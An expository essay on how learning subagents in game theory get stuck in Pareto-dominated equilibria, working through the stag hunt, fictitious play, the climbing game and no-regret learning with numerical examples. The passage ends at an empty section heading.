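# Learning subagents stuck in equilibria that are worse for all of them

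## Subagents, equilibria and Pareto dominance

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others do. Economists mostly apply it to people and firms, but it also applies to the parts of a single system if each part chooses its own actions and has its own payoff, a number that measures how well it does. Such a part is called a subagent, and the system made up of all the subagents is called a collection.

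A collection of subagents can settle into a state where no subagent can raise its own payoff by changing its behaviour alone, even though some other joint behaviour would give every subagent a higher payoff. Learning often doesn't fix this. Several well-studied learning rules lead a collection into the worse behaviour and keep it there while the subagents continue adjusting to their results.

### One system, several choosers

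Describing a system as a collection of subagents is a modeling choice. The modeler has to decide which part controls which action and what payoff each part receives from every combination of actions.

Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questioned the assumption that one person's choices are easier to theorise about than a group's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* retells his example of a prisoner's dilemma within a single person. Someone hungry can buy chocolate gelato, orange sherbet, a granola bar or nothing. The person's health-conscious side, "Arnold", ranks these from best to worst as granola, sherbet, nothing, gelato. The taste-conscious side, "Eppie", ranks them gelato, sherbet, nothing, granola. Each side can insist on its favourite or accept a compromise. If both accept, the person buys sherbet; if only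 one insists, that side gets its favourite; if both insist, the person buys nothing. Arnold does better by insisting whatever Eppie does. If Eppie accepts, insisting gets Arnold granola instead of sherbet, and if Eppie insists, it prevents the person from buying gelato, which Arnold ranks below nothing. The same reasoning applies to Eppie, so both insist and the person goes hungry, although both sides rank sherbet above nothing.

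The subagent description explains something only where the parts act separately. The person might instead take a weighted average of the two sides' utilities and buy whatever scores highest, in which case there is no game to analyse.

In a wind farm, each turbine has a setting for how much power it takes from the wind. The turbines affect each other through the air, so a control method that works well for a single turbine can work badly for the whole array. In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2011) model each turbine as an agent with its own choices and objective. No turbine observes the others' settings, and engineers understand the aerodynamics too poorly to write a formula linking those settings to total output, so each turbine has to learn from the power it produces. Most of the learning algorithms then available for such systems came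 with a proof that they reach a Nash equilibrium (defined below), but Marden and colleagues warn that a Nash equilibrium may be very inefficient for the system as a whole.

Marden and Shamma (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Learning in Distributed Control*, write that the designer of such a system has to design both the components' incentives and the rules by which components react to one another's decisions. Either can lead to a bad result. The essay *Why Not Subagents?* recounts an argument that one can view a broad class of systems as markets or committees of utility-maximising subagents. Whether such subagents would use contracts to escape a bad equilibrium is a separate question.

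### A stag hunt with two actions

Two subagents each play A or B. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) uses the following payoffs, with the row subagent's payoff first in each cell.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Play B** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a hare. A corresponds to hunting stag and B to hunting hare. In the simplest version, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, also allows the variant in the table, where a hare hunter gets 3 instead of 2 when the other hunts stag, because they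 aren't competing for hares.

A subagent's best reply is the action that pays it most, given what it expects the others to do. Let p be the probability, in one subagent's estimate, that the other will play A. Playing A earns 4p on average, since it pays 4 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Playing B earns 3p + 2(1 − p), which comes to 2 + p. So A is the best reply only if

4p > 2 + p, that is, p > 2/3.

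A subagent that believes the other has a 60 percent chance of playing A should still play B, even though (A, A) is the outcome it most prefers.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of independently chosen strategies from which no subagent gains by changing alone. Formally, uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every subagent i and every alternative strategy a′ᵢ, where uᵢ is the payoff of subagent i, aᵢ is its strategy and a₋ᵢ is everyone else's. (A, A) is an equilibrium because a subagent that switches to B alone lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. (B, B) is also an equilibrium, because a subagent that switches to A alone lowers its payoff from 2 to 0. The mismatched pairs are not equilibria, because the A-player could raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by switching, and the B-player could raise its payoff from 3 to 4. In a third equilibrium, each subagent randomises, playing A with probability 2/3, and receives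 about 2.67 on average. This equilibrium is fragile because any change in a subagent's estimate of the other's probability of playing A makes one action strictly better for it.

The Nash condition tests unilateral deviations, changes by one subagent with the rest held still. A joint deviation, in which both subagents leave B at once, would gain each of them 2, and the condition is blind to it. (The same goes for correlated equilibrium, the looser notion that suits learners whose aim is to avoid regret.)

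Pareto dominance allows for several subagents changing their actions at once. An outcome is Pareto-dominated if at least one subagent prefers some other feasible outcome and none finds it worse. The equilibrium (B, B) is Pareto-dominated because each subagent gets 2 there and 4 at (A, A).

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Both equilibria are stable, so stability alone doesn't determine which one the subagents play. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two standards for comparing equilibria, and in this game the two standards rank them differently.

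The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every subagent at least as much as any other equilibrium does. Here that is (A, A).

Risk dominance compares equilibria by what each subagent would lose by departing alone. In a game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of those losses. A subagent that leaves (A, A) alone loses 1, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. One that leaves (B, B) alone loses 2, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4, and (B, B) is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, it is quicker to compare each action's average payoff, assuming the other subagent is equally likely to choose either action. A earns 2 on average and B earns 2.5. Christianos and colleagues use this calculation to explain why so many learning algorithms end at (B, B). The algorithms play nearly at random at the start of training, so each learner faces something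 close to a 50:50 opponent and shifts towards B, which makes A a worse choice for the other.

Caution alone also favours B, which guarantees at least 2, whereas A guarantees nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly doubts that maximising the worst case makes much sense in a stag hunt. That rule suits a contest against an opponent who gains from one's losses, but here each subagent may be content for the other to do well.

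The two standards disagree because of the particular rewards in this game. If the reward at (A, A) rises from 4 to 6, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 2/5, so A is the best reply to a 50:50 guess and (A, A) is dominant in both senses. Adding subagents makes A riskier. In a larger game where A pays 4 if everyone plays A and 0 otherwise, and B pays 3 if all the others play A and 2 otherwise, a subagent should play A only if it is more than two-thirds sure that all the others will. With ten subagents acting independently, each of the other nine must play A with a probability of about 95.6 percent. With a thousand, the required probability is about 99.96 percent. Skyrms finds the same point in Hume, who thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not.

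### Two different failures

The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a subagent that plays B against A earns 5 instead of 3. People often confuse the two games because in both of them everyone can end up with less than was available. After the change, B earns more than A whether the other subagent plays A (5 rather than 4) or B (2 rather than 0). By the earlier calculation, A is the best reply only if 4p > 2 + 3p, which is impossible because it requires the probability p to exceed 2. Each subagent therefore plays B however confident it is that the other will play A, and (A, A) is no longer an equilibrium.

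That is a prisoner's dilemma, and Kavka's snack buyer is in one. Both sides prefer sherbet to nothing, but each would abandon the compromise as soon as it could count on the other to keep it. The incentives have to change, for instance through a penalty that brings the 5 back down to 3, because better forecasts don't help.

In the stag hunt, (A, A) is already an equilibrium, so only the subagents' expectations have to change. Once both expect A, neither has any reason to switch, and nobody needs to enforce the arrangement. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) traces the distinction to a 1967 article by Amartya Sen on saving and investment, which contrasted an "isolation paradox", where defecting is best whatever the others do, with an "assurance problem", where cooperating is best if everyone else cooperates. Players in the assurance game lack enough confidence in one another.

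A change in circumstances can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, or the reverse. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2009) describes two men in a rowing boat with a hot dinner waiting across the lake. If they sit one behind the other and each has a set of oars, each will row regardless of what the other does, and cooperation is easy. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles, so the game is a stag hunt. If they have their two sets of oars back but no dinner is waiting, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

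Repetition is a particularly important change of this kind. In his 2001 address Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 4 to a lone defector whose partner gets 1. After every round there is a 60 percent chance of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. He compares two strategies, always defecting and a "trigger" strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. On average, two trigger players earn 7.5 each and two constant defectors earn 5 each, while in a mixed pair the defector gets 7 and the trigger player 4. The repeated game is therefore a stag hunt, and its threshold is again 2/3, so the trigger strategy is the better choice only for a player more than two-thirds confident that the other has adopted it too. The snack buyer's subagents may also be playing an indefinitely repeated game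 if the same ones make the decision on every occasion, according to a suggestion by Peterson reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Arnold and Eppie could then sustain cooperation if each were confident enough that the other would cooperate too, whereas in a single game each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

The stag hunt is the main subject here. It is the more puzzling of the two failures because the usual explanation, that somebody profits from spoiling the good outcome, does not apply.

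### Shared payoffs and lock-in

Paying every subagent the same amount in every outcome creates an identical-interest game, which can still have a bad equilibrium. Such a game cannot be a prisoner's dilemma, because no subagent can raise the highest shared payoff by changing alone, so the best outcome is always an equilibrium. If a mismatch in the running example paid both subagents 0, the threshold for A would drop to 1/3, making (A, A) much easier to reach, but (B, B) would still be an equilibrium, because switching alone would lower both subagents' payoffs from 2 to 0. The original table is not an identical-interest game, because its mismatches pay 0 and 3, but it belongs to the wider family that Christianos and colleagues call no-conflict games, in which all the agents have the same favourite outcomes.

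Whether a collection stays at a bad equilibrium depends on its learning rule as well as its payoffs. Lock-in means that the rule will not move the collection from its present equilibrium, so the same payoffs can produce lock-in under one rule and not under another. Skyrms considers replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies spread through a population according to their payoffs, and asks how a population of hare hunters could become stag hunters. He answers, "you can't!" When nearly everyone hunts hare, hunting hare has the highest payoff, and any small group of stag hunters shrinks. He adds that the reasoning holds for a large class of adaptive rules.

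The same thing happens to two subagents at (B, B). Suppose each puts the chance of the other playing A at 10 percent. The expected payoff is then 0.4 for A and 2.1 for B, so both play B, and neither sees anything that would raise its estimate. If one of them tries A anyway, it earns 0. Reasoning from self-interest offers no obvious way out either. Skyrms observes that for hare hunters to become stag hunters, each must change her beliefs about what the other will do, and that standard rational-choice theory does not explain how or why that would happen. A theory of learning is supposed to explain how expectations change. Both subagents can read the whole table, and both rank (A, A) first, so why would they keep earning 2 each instead of 4 if they learn from experience?

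## Fictitious play and where it stops

While two subagents stay at (B, B), every new round shows them B again, so each becomes surer that the other will play B. How hard it is for them to leave depends on the rule they use to turn past rounds into expectations. The classic rule is fictitious play, in which each player assumes that the other will keep choosing each action as often as it has in the past, and plays the best reply. George W. Brown published the rule in 1951 as a way to calculate the value of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists later studied it as a model of learning.

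### The rule step by step

Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, set the rule out for two players who see each other's past actions.

1. Before the first round, each player gives every action of the other a weight of zero or more, with at least one weight above zero. These weights work like imaginary past observations.
2. After each round, each player adds 1 to the weight of the action that the other has just played.
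3. Each player divides the weights by their total and takes the results as the probabilities of the other's next action.
4. Each player plays a best reply to those probabilities. If two actions tie, some convention has to decide between them.

It is easier by hand to score each action by the total payoff it would have earned against everything the other player has done so far, including the imaginary observations. Dividing each score by the number of observations gives that action's expected payoff, so the action with the highest score is the best reply.

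In the stag hunt, a subagent that puts the chance of the other playing A at 10 percent might start with a weight of 1 on A and 9 on B. Its score for A is 4 × 1 = 4 and its score for B is 3 × 1 + 2 × 9 = 21, so it plays B. If the other subagent starts the same way, it also plays B, and each subagent's score for B rises by 2 every round while its score for A stays at 4. After 90 rounds, each subagent's estimate of the chance that the other plays A has fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent.

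The same thing happens at every strict equilibrium, meaning one where any player who changes action alone does strictly worse. When the players reach such an equilibrium, each has chosen an action whose score is at least as high as any alternative's. The round adds one more observation of the other player's equilibrium action, against which the player's own equilibrium action earns strictly more than any alternative. Its lead therefore grows, so the player repeats it, and the lead grows by the same amount again. In the stag hunt, B's lead grows by 2 per round at (B, B), and A's lead grows by 1 per round at (A, A).

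Fudenberg and Kreps state the proposition that once fictitious players have played a strict equilibrium, they play it in every later round. They add that a suitable choice of starting weights can make play stick at any strict equilibrium, including Pareto-dominated ones. As a partial converse, any combination of actions that the players repeat in all but finitely many rounds must be a Nash equilibrium.

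A player using fictitious play looks only one round ahead and assumes that the other player's behavior is fixed. Fudenberg and Kreps are uneasy about this because each player learns while assuming that the others do not. They also give an example in which a player who knows that the other uses fictitious play does better by manipulating the other's beliefs.

In the stag hunt, a subagent could manipulate its partner this way by playing A in every round. Suppose the partner starts with weights of 1 on A and 9 on B. It switches to A once its weight on A is more than twice its weight on B, which takes 18 rounds. The first subagent gives up 2 in each of those rounds, or 36 in all. After that it gets 2 more per round than it would have at (B, B), so it makes up the loss within another 18 rounds. A fictitious player never does this, because B gives it a higher payoff than A in each of the first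 18 rounds.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Fictitious play does not always lead to an equilibrium, and much of the research on it has tried to find the games in which it does. For subagents that share a payoff, the main result is in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests* (Monderer and Shapley, 1996), which proves that every game with identical interests has the "fictitious play property".

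Monderer and Sela (1997) define that property in *Fictitious Play and No-Cycling Conditions*. For any margin, however small, and any initial actions and beliefs, there is a round after which the players' beliefs always lie within that margin of some Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium. It could be the best, the worst or one in which the players randomise, and the definition even allows the nearest equilibrium to differ from one round to the next.

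Monderer and Shapley use "identical interests" in a wide sense. The players need not receive the same payoffs, as long as their best replies are always the same as in some game where they do. The stag hunt meets this condition. If p is the probability that the other plays A, then A beats B by

4p − (2 + p) = 3p − 2.

Now take a different game, in which both subagents receive 1 if both play A, 2 if both play B, and 0 if they differ. Here A beats B by

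p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2.

The two margins are identical, so fictitious play produces the same sequence of actions in both games if it starts from the same beliefs and breaks ties the same way. Yet (B, B) is the worse equilibrium for everyone in the first game and the best outcome for everyone in the second. Fictitious play compares each subagent's own actions, and this comparison does not show which equilibrium the subagents prefer. So no theorem covering both games can guarantee that fictitious play ends at the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

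### The climbing game by hand

Researchers on multi-agent learning often use a three-action game called the climbing game. Both players receive the payoff in the cell they land on.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row plays 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, (1, 1) and (2, 2), with Row's action listed first. Both are strict, and both players prefer the one with a payoff of 11 to the one with a payoff of 7.

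Give each player one imaginary observation of each of the other's actions, and let a player who faces a tie stay with its current action. Row's opening scores are the sums across each row of the table:

- action 1: 11 − 30 + 0 = −19
- action 2: −30 + 7 + 6 = −17
- action 3: 0 + 0 + 5 = 5

Column's opening scores are the sums down each column:

- action 1: 11 − 30 + 0 = −19
- action 2: −30 + 7 + 0 = −23
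- action 3: 0 + 6 + 5 = 11

Both players choose action 3 and earn 5 each per round. Against an opponent who plays 3, Row's action 2 would have earned 6. Action 2 starts 22 points behind action 3 and gains one point per round, so it leads after 23 rounds. Row then switches to action 2, and the players earn 6 each. By this time Column's action 3 has 126 points and its action 2 still has −23, a gap of 149. Against Row's new choice, Column's action 2 would earn 7 per round and its action 3 earns 6, so Column needs another 150 rounds before it switches.

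| Rounds completed | Row's scores for 1, 2, 3 | Column's scores for 1, 2, 3 | Next round | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19, −17, 5 | −19, −23, 11 | (3, 3) | 5 |
| 22 | −19, 115, 115 | −19, −23, 121 | (3, 3) | 5 |
| 23 | −19, 121, 120 | −19, −23, 126 | (2, 3) | 6 |
| 172 | −19, 1015, 865 | −4489, 1020, 1020 | (2, 3) | 6 |
| 173 | −19, 1021, 870 | −4519, 1027, 1026 | (2, 2) | 7 |

The players earn 5 for 23 rounds, 6 for the next 150, and 7 from round 174 on. They stay at (2, 2) because it is a strict equilibrium. Each round there adds 7 to each player's score for action 2 and subtracts 30 from their score for action 1.

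The payoff only rises along this path, and Monderer and Sela's "improvement principle" explains why. Exact ties aside, when a fictitious player switches, its new action does better than its old one against the action the other player has just played. Before that observation, the old action was the better reply to the player's belief. Afterwards the new action was, so it must be the better reply to the action just observed. If only one player switches and the payoff is shared, the switch raises the payoff of the whole collection.

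That is also why the players never reach 11. Of the four cells one change away from (1, 1), two pay −30 and two pay 0. The direct route from (2, 2) passes through −30, and even the best sequence of single changes passes through a cell that pays 0. Fictitious play moves toward higher payoffs, and no route from 7 to 11 rises at every step. The players could in principle avoid the low-paying cells by switching to action 1 in the same round, but both would have to score action 1 highest, and here its scores never rise.

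The starting weights determine which equilibrium the players reach. If each player begins with four imaginary observations of action 1 instead of one, Row's opening scores are 14, −107 and 5, and Column's are 14, −113 and 11. Both then play 1 and earn 11 from the first round. With three imaginary observations, they start at (3, 3) again and end at (2, 2), only more slowly, and each then earns 4 points less per round than at (1, 1).

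In Brown's own version the players took turns, as Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out. The second player sees the first player's newest action before replying to it, whereas nearly all the later literature lets both update at once. Berger shows that the older version allows a very short proof of convergence. When players update in turn, every switch follows a chain of one or two single changes, each of which benefits the player who makes it. In a game with shared payoffs such changes can never lead round in a circle, because the payoff would have to be higher than itself on return. There are only finitely many cells, so the climb must end at one from which no single change is an improvement. (The proof assumes that no player is ever indifferent between two of its actions against a given action of the other. It also covers the wider class of ordinal potential games,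 in which a single function rises whenever any player gains by changing alone.)

Such a cell may be only a local maximum. If the players take turns in the climbing game, with the same starting weights, the stage with a payoff of 6 lasts 149 rounds instead of 150, and they still finish with a payoff of 7.

### Converging beliefs, failing play

In the climbing game, the players at least reach an equilibrium and receive its payoff. The theorem guarantees only that the players' beliefs converge to an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Kreps give an example in which this happens while the players earn nothing.

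In their game, each player chooses to insist or yield. If one player insists and the other yields, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose the same action, each gets 0. If the other player insists with probability q, a player gets 2(1 − q) on average by insisting and q by yielding, so insisting is better whenever q is below 2/3.

If both players start with the same weights, say 1 on "insist" and √2 on "yield", their beliefs stay the same and they always make the same choice. They both insist twice, which pushes the estimate of q above 2/3. Then they both yield once, which brings it back down, and the pattern repeats forever. Each player's estimate converges to 2/3, the probability in the equilibrium where both randomise. Each expects to earn about 2/3 per round, the average payoff in that equilibrium, but receives 0 every time.

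Even when players share a payoff, their beliefs under fictitious play can converge while they keep failing to coordinate. Suppose both players get 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. Their beliefs can approach the equilibrium in which each randomises 50:50, even though their actions never match. Monderer and Shapley's theorem holds in this game, but the players still earn nothing. Fudenberg and Kreps concluded that convergence of beliefs was the wrong test of whether players have learned to randomise, and proposed requiring the players' intended behaviour to converge as well.

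This example shouldn't cause much worry, at least with two actions, according to Sela and Herreiner (1997), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*. They studied two-player, two-action games in which both players get 0 if their actions don't match, and noted that every two-action coordination game has the same best replies as one of these. In almost every such game, two fictitious players coordinate from some round onwards with probability one, whatever their starting beliefs. The result is probabilistic because they let players break ties at random.

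The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two players with actions a and b never match. Whenever the first plays a, the second plays b, so the first player's frequency of a must equal the second player's frequency of b. The beliefs must also converge to the equilibrium in which both players randomise. Permanent failure is therefore possible only if, in that equilibrium, the first plays a exactly as often as the second plays b. A small change to one player's payoffs breaks this equality. Even when the equality holds, permanent failure requires irrational numbers in the payoffs or the starting beliefs, as in the example with √2. With rational numbers, ties keep arising, and a random choice between tied actions eventually breaks the pattern.

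Fudenberg and Kreps knew that their example was exceptional among two-action games. They conjectured that more robust examples exist in larger games, but could not prove it.

### Squabbles and chases

With more actions, even the beliefs may fail to settle. Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, constructed two games where this happens. In both, any pair of matching actions is a strict equilibrium, so a single accidental match would make play settle there permanently. Neither game has identical interests in Monderer and Shapley's sense, because their theorem would then rule out this failure.

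The first is the doctrines game, in which two groups of academics periodically announce a position. There are three doctrines, A, B and C, each in two versions, and both groups would like to announce the same version of the same doctrine. In Monderer and Sela's payoffs, full agreement gives each group 24. A squabble, in which the groups announce different versions of the same doctrine, gives each 6. If one group announces B and the other announces A, the first gets 18 and the second gets 0. The same goes for C against B and for A against C. Two further actions serve only to start the first disagreement.

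Suppose the groups disagree over which version of A to use. In each round, each group adopts the version the other has just announced, so they swap versions and still disagree. Over two such rounds, either version of A would have earned a group 24 + 6 = 30 against what the other announced, while B would have earned 18 + 18 = 36, so B gains 6 points on A every two rounds. Eventually both groups drop A in the same round and begin to disagree over versions of B. Later they move on to C, and then back to A.

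The first three squabbles last 2, 14 and 74 rounds. After that, the length of each squabble is six times the length of the previous one minus five times the length of the one before that, so the fourth lasts 6 × 74 − 5 × 14 = 374 rounds. Each squabble is about five times as long as the previous one, so when it ends it makes up roughly four-fifths of all rounds played so far. The players' beliefs keep swinging from one doctrine to another and never come close to an equilibrium, and both groups earn 6 per round when they could have earned 24.

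Foster and Young admit that this game is "somewhat delicate". A slight change in the payoffs spoils the pattern, and a single departure by one group can lead both to agreement. Their second game is meant to be more robust. In it, Rick and Cathy are in love but are not allowed to communicate. Once a day, each books a position on a merry-go-round with an odd number of positions, at least seven. If they book the same position, they ride side by side and each gets a payoff of 6. If they sit almost opposite each other, the one who has to crane their neck less gets 5 and the other gets 4.

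After a suitable opening, fictitious play makes Rick and Cathy chase each other. Rick moves one place clockwise, Cathy later does the same, and they circle forever on nearly opposite sides. The number of rides between moves more than doubles with every two moves. In a worked example with seven positions, the first waits in the chase are 8, 14, 23 and 54 rides, and the longest that Foster and Young list is 99,719. The loss is smaller than in the doctrines game, since a payoff of 4 or 5 is not much worse than 6. But the waits grow so quickly that the most recent positions always dominate the record, and the players' beliefs stay away from every equilibrium.

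Foster and Young argue that the rule has too little randomness to escape from an unproductive path and gives too much weight to the distant past. Sela and Herreiner showed that players who remember only a fixed number of recent rounds can still miscoordinate forever in a wide range of two-action games. Adding random disturbances to this limited memory does bring the players to a coordinated equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

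### One equilibrium, very far away

In all these games the players had several equilibria to choose from. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, removed that difficulty. They constructed games with a shared payoff and only one equilibrium, which is also the best outcome in the table. Monderer and Shapley's theorem then leaves no doubt about where fictitious play ends up. The trouble is how long it takes to get there. This is their game with four actions for each player:

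| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 | Column plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Row plays 2** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row plays 3** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **Row plays 4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players start in the bottom left corner, where they earn 1. From there the payoffs form a spiral, with each next higher payoff in the same row or column as the last. Fictitious play follows the spiral one step at a time. When Panageas and colleagues ran it, the players took these steps in rounds 2, 4, 11, 38, 174 and 990, reaching 7 only with the last.

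The waits lengthen for the same reason as in the climbing game. By round 38, Row's action 3 has built up a score of 136, while action 2 has earned nothing. Once Column switches to its action 2, Row's action 2 gains one point per round on action 3, so Row takes 136 rounds to switch. Meanwhile, Column's current action builds up its own score, which the next action on the spiral will have to overtake.

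In a game with n actions per player, the number of rounds before the players first reach the equilibrium grows at least in proportion to

4ⁿ × ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴.

This expression is about 1.4 billion for ten actions and about 3 × 10³⁰ for twenty. The bound holds however the players break ties. It applies only when play starts in that one corner, but a random start lands there with probability 1/n², so the expected wait still grows faster than exponentially. This is not lock-in, because none of the cells along the way is an equilibrium and the players eventually leave each one, but the difference hardly matters for a system that runs for a limited time.

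*On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Swenson and Kar, 2017) studies a continuous-time version of fictitious play, in which strategies move smoothly towards the best reply. It covers potential games, a class that includes every game with a shared payoff. For almost every such game and almost every starting point, play converges quickly to an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Its distance from the set of equilibria at time t is at most c·e⁻ᵗ, for some constant c.

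However, the constant c depends on the game and the starting point. In Swenson and Kar's proof, c grows exponentially with the time it takes for the players' best replies to stop changing. The rapid approach begins only after the last change, which comes very late in the twenty-action spiral.

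## No-regret learning and correlated equilibrium

Fictitious play does not guarantee how much a learner will earn. The insist-or-yield players described above earned nothing in any round, although each could have earned about 2/3 per round by sticking to one action. No-regret learning rules out this failure, because whatever the others do, a no-regret learner eventually earns almost as much per round as its best fixed action would have earned against the same moves. Two subagents that play (B, B) forever fully meet this standard.

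### Two kinds of regret

Suppose that in round t a learner plays aₜ, the others play bₜ, and the learner receives u(aₜ, bₜ). After T rounds, its external regret per round is

maxₐ (1/T) Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

The sum compares the learner's payoffs with those it would have received by playing a single action a in every round against the moves the others actually made. The maximum picks the best such action.

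Swap regret allows a finer comparison. Let f be a rule that names a substitute for each action, possibly the action itself. Swap regret per round is

max_f (1/T) Σₜ [u(f(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

For example, a rule might replace every use of paper with rock and leave scissors unchanged. A rule can also replace every action with the same one, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors to show that a player can have zero external regret but positive swap regret. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a tie scores −6 for both players. Suppose the players alternate between scissors against paper and paper against scissors. Each averages 0. Always playing rock would also have averaged 0, and always playing paper or scissors would have done worse because of the ties, so external regret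 is zero. But whenever a player chose paper, the opponent chose scissors. Replacing paper with rock would have turned all those losses into wins, for an average of 1, so swap regret is 1 per round.

With only two actions, zero external regret implies zero swap regret, because switching to A in every round changes only the rounds in which the learner played B, just as the rule "replace B with A" does. Requiring zero swap regret in the stag hunt is therefore no stricter than requiring zero external regret.

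### Exponential weights

A learner can play whichever action would have earned the most so far. Computer scientists call this rule "follow the leader", and Hartline describes it as the one-player version of fictitious play. It keeps regret low when each round's payoffs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It fails against an adversary, who can predict the learner's next action and give it a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner then earns nothing, while at least one fixed action would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds. The same method defeats every deterministic rule, so a guarantee against all opponents requires randomising.

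Exponential weights does this by giving the highest probability to the action with the highest total payoff so far, while still giving every other action some probability. Let Uₐ be the total that action a would have earned so far, the same score that a fictitious player keeps, and let payoffs lie between 0 and h. In each round the algorithm works as follows.

1. It gives each action the weight (1 + ε)^(Uₐ/h), where ε is a learning rate above zero.
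2. It divides each weight by the sum of the weights and uses the results as probabilities.
3. It draws an action, observes what every action would have paid, and updates the totals.

With k actions, T rounds and ε = √(ln k / T), Hartline proves that expected external regret per round is at most

2h√(ln k / T).

In the stag hunt, where h is 4 and k is 2, the bound is about 0.67 after 100 rounds and 0.067 after 10,000, if the learner sets ε to suit the number of rounds. The bound holds for any sequence of moves by the other subagent.

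Step 3 requires more information than some learners have. A wind turbine, for example, observes only the power from the setting it used. The Exp3 algorithm handles this case by dividing each observed payoff by the probability of the action that produced it, and recording zero for the other actions. These estimates are right on average, as long as the learner tries every action occasionally. The best bound that Hartline quotes for Exp3 is 2.63h√(k ln k / T), or about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds of the stag hunt.

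To achieve low swap regret, Hartline uses a construction from Blum and Mansour that combines several external-regret algorithms. The learner runs a separate copy of an external-regret algorithm for each of its k actions, and each copy searches for a better substitute for its action. The learner sets its probabilities so that it consults each action's copy with the same probability that it plays that action. If each copy's external regret is at most r per round, the combined algorithm's swap regret is at most kr per round.

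### The stag hunt from two starting points

Now let both subagents in the stag hunt use exponential weights. To keep luck out of the calculation, suppose each one sees the other's probability of playing A instead of its actual move. If that probability is p, A's total gains 3p − 2 on B's total in that round, the same margin as in fictitious play. With ε = 1, each subagent multiplies its odds of playing A by

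2^((3p − 2)/4).

The multiplier is below 1 when p is below 2/3 and above 1 when p is above 2/3. If both subagents start at the same p, their values of p stay equal and move steadily away from 2/3.

| Rounds completed | Chance of A, starting at 0.5 | Chance of A, starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.722 |
| 10 | 0.176 | 0.756 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.861 |
| 40 | below 0.001 | 0.991 |

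The pair that starts at 0.7 approaches (A, A) and a payoff of 4. The pair that starts at 0.5 approaches (B, B). Its members average 2.25 each in the first round, when they choose at random, and end up with 2, so learning has made both of them worse off. A smaller ε slows the movement but leaves the dividing line at 2/3. (Unequal starting points require a map of the basins of attraction.)

Exponential weights normally starts at 0.5 because it gives every action the same weight before the first round. To start at 0.7, each subagent has to give A extra initial weight, much like the imaginary observations in fictitious play.

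The algorithm's no-regret guarantee holds in both cases. For the pair that starts at 0.5, the best fixed action in hindsight is B. Each subagent scores about 4.3 points less in total than if it had always played B, however long the game lasts, because it soon stops trying A. Its average regret per round therefore goes to zero. But each subagent eventually scores almost 2 points less per round than it would at (A, A).

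### Zero regret at half the payoff

The calculation is even simpler if the subagents play (B, B) from the start. After T rounds each has earned 2T. Always playing A against the partner's actual moves would have earned 0, and always playing B would have earned the same 2T. The best fixed action therefore offers no improvement, and external regret is

max(0 − 2, 2 − 2) = 0.

Swap regret is also zero, because the subagent never used A and replacing B with A would have lowered its payoff by 2 per round. At (A, A) it would have received 4T in total. It received only half of that, even though it has no regret of either kind.

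Both formulas change the learner's action while holding bₜ fixed. Moving from (B, B) to (A, A) requires both learners to switch in the same round, and neither formula includes a joint change. An algorithm that is better at minimizing regret cannot help, because regret is already low enough.

Regret also depends only on the differences in payoff between a subagent's own actions, given the partner's moves. These differences are the same in the stag hunt as in the earlier game with the same best replies, where (B, B) is the best outcome, so any sequence of moves produces the same regret in both games.

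### What the record of play converges to

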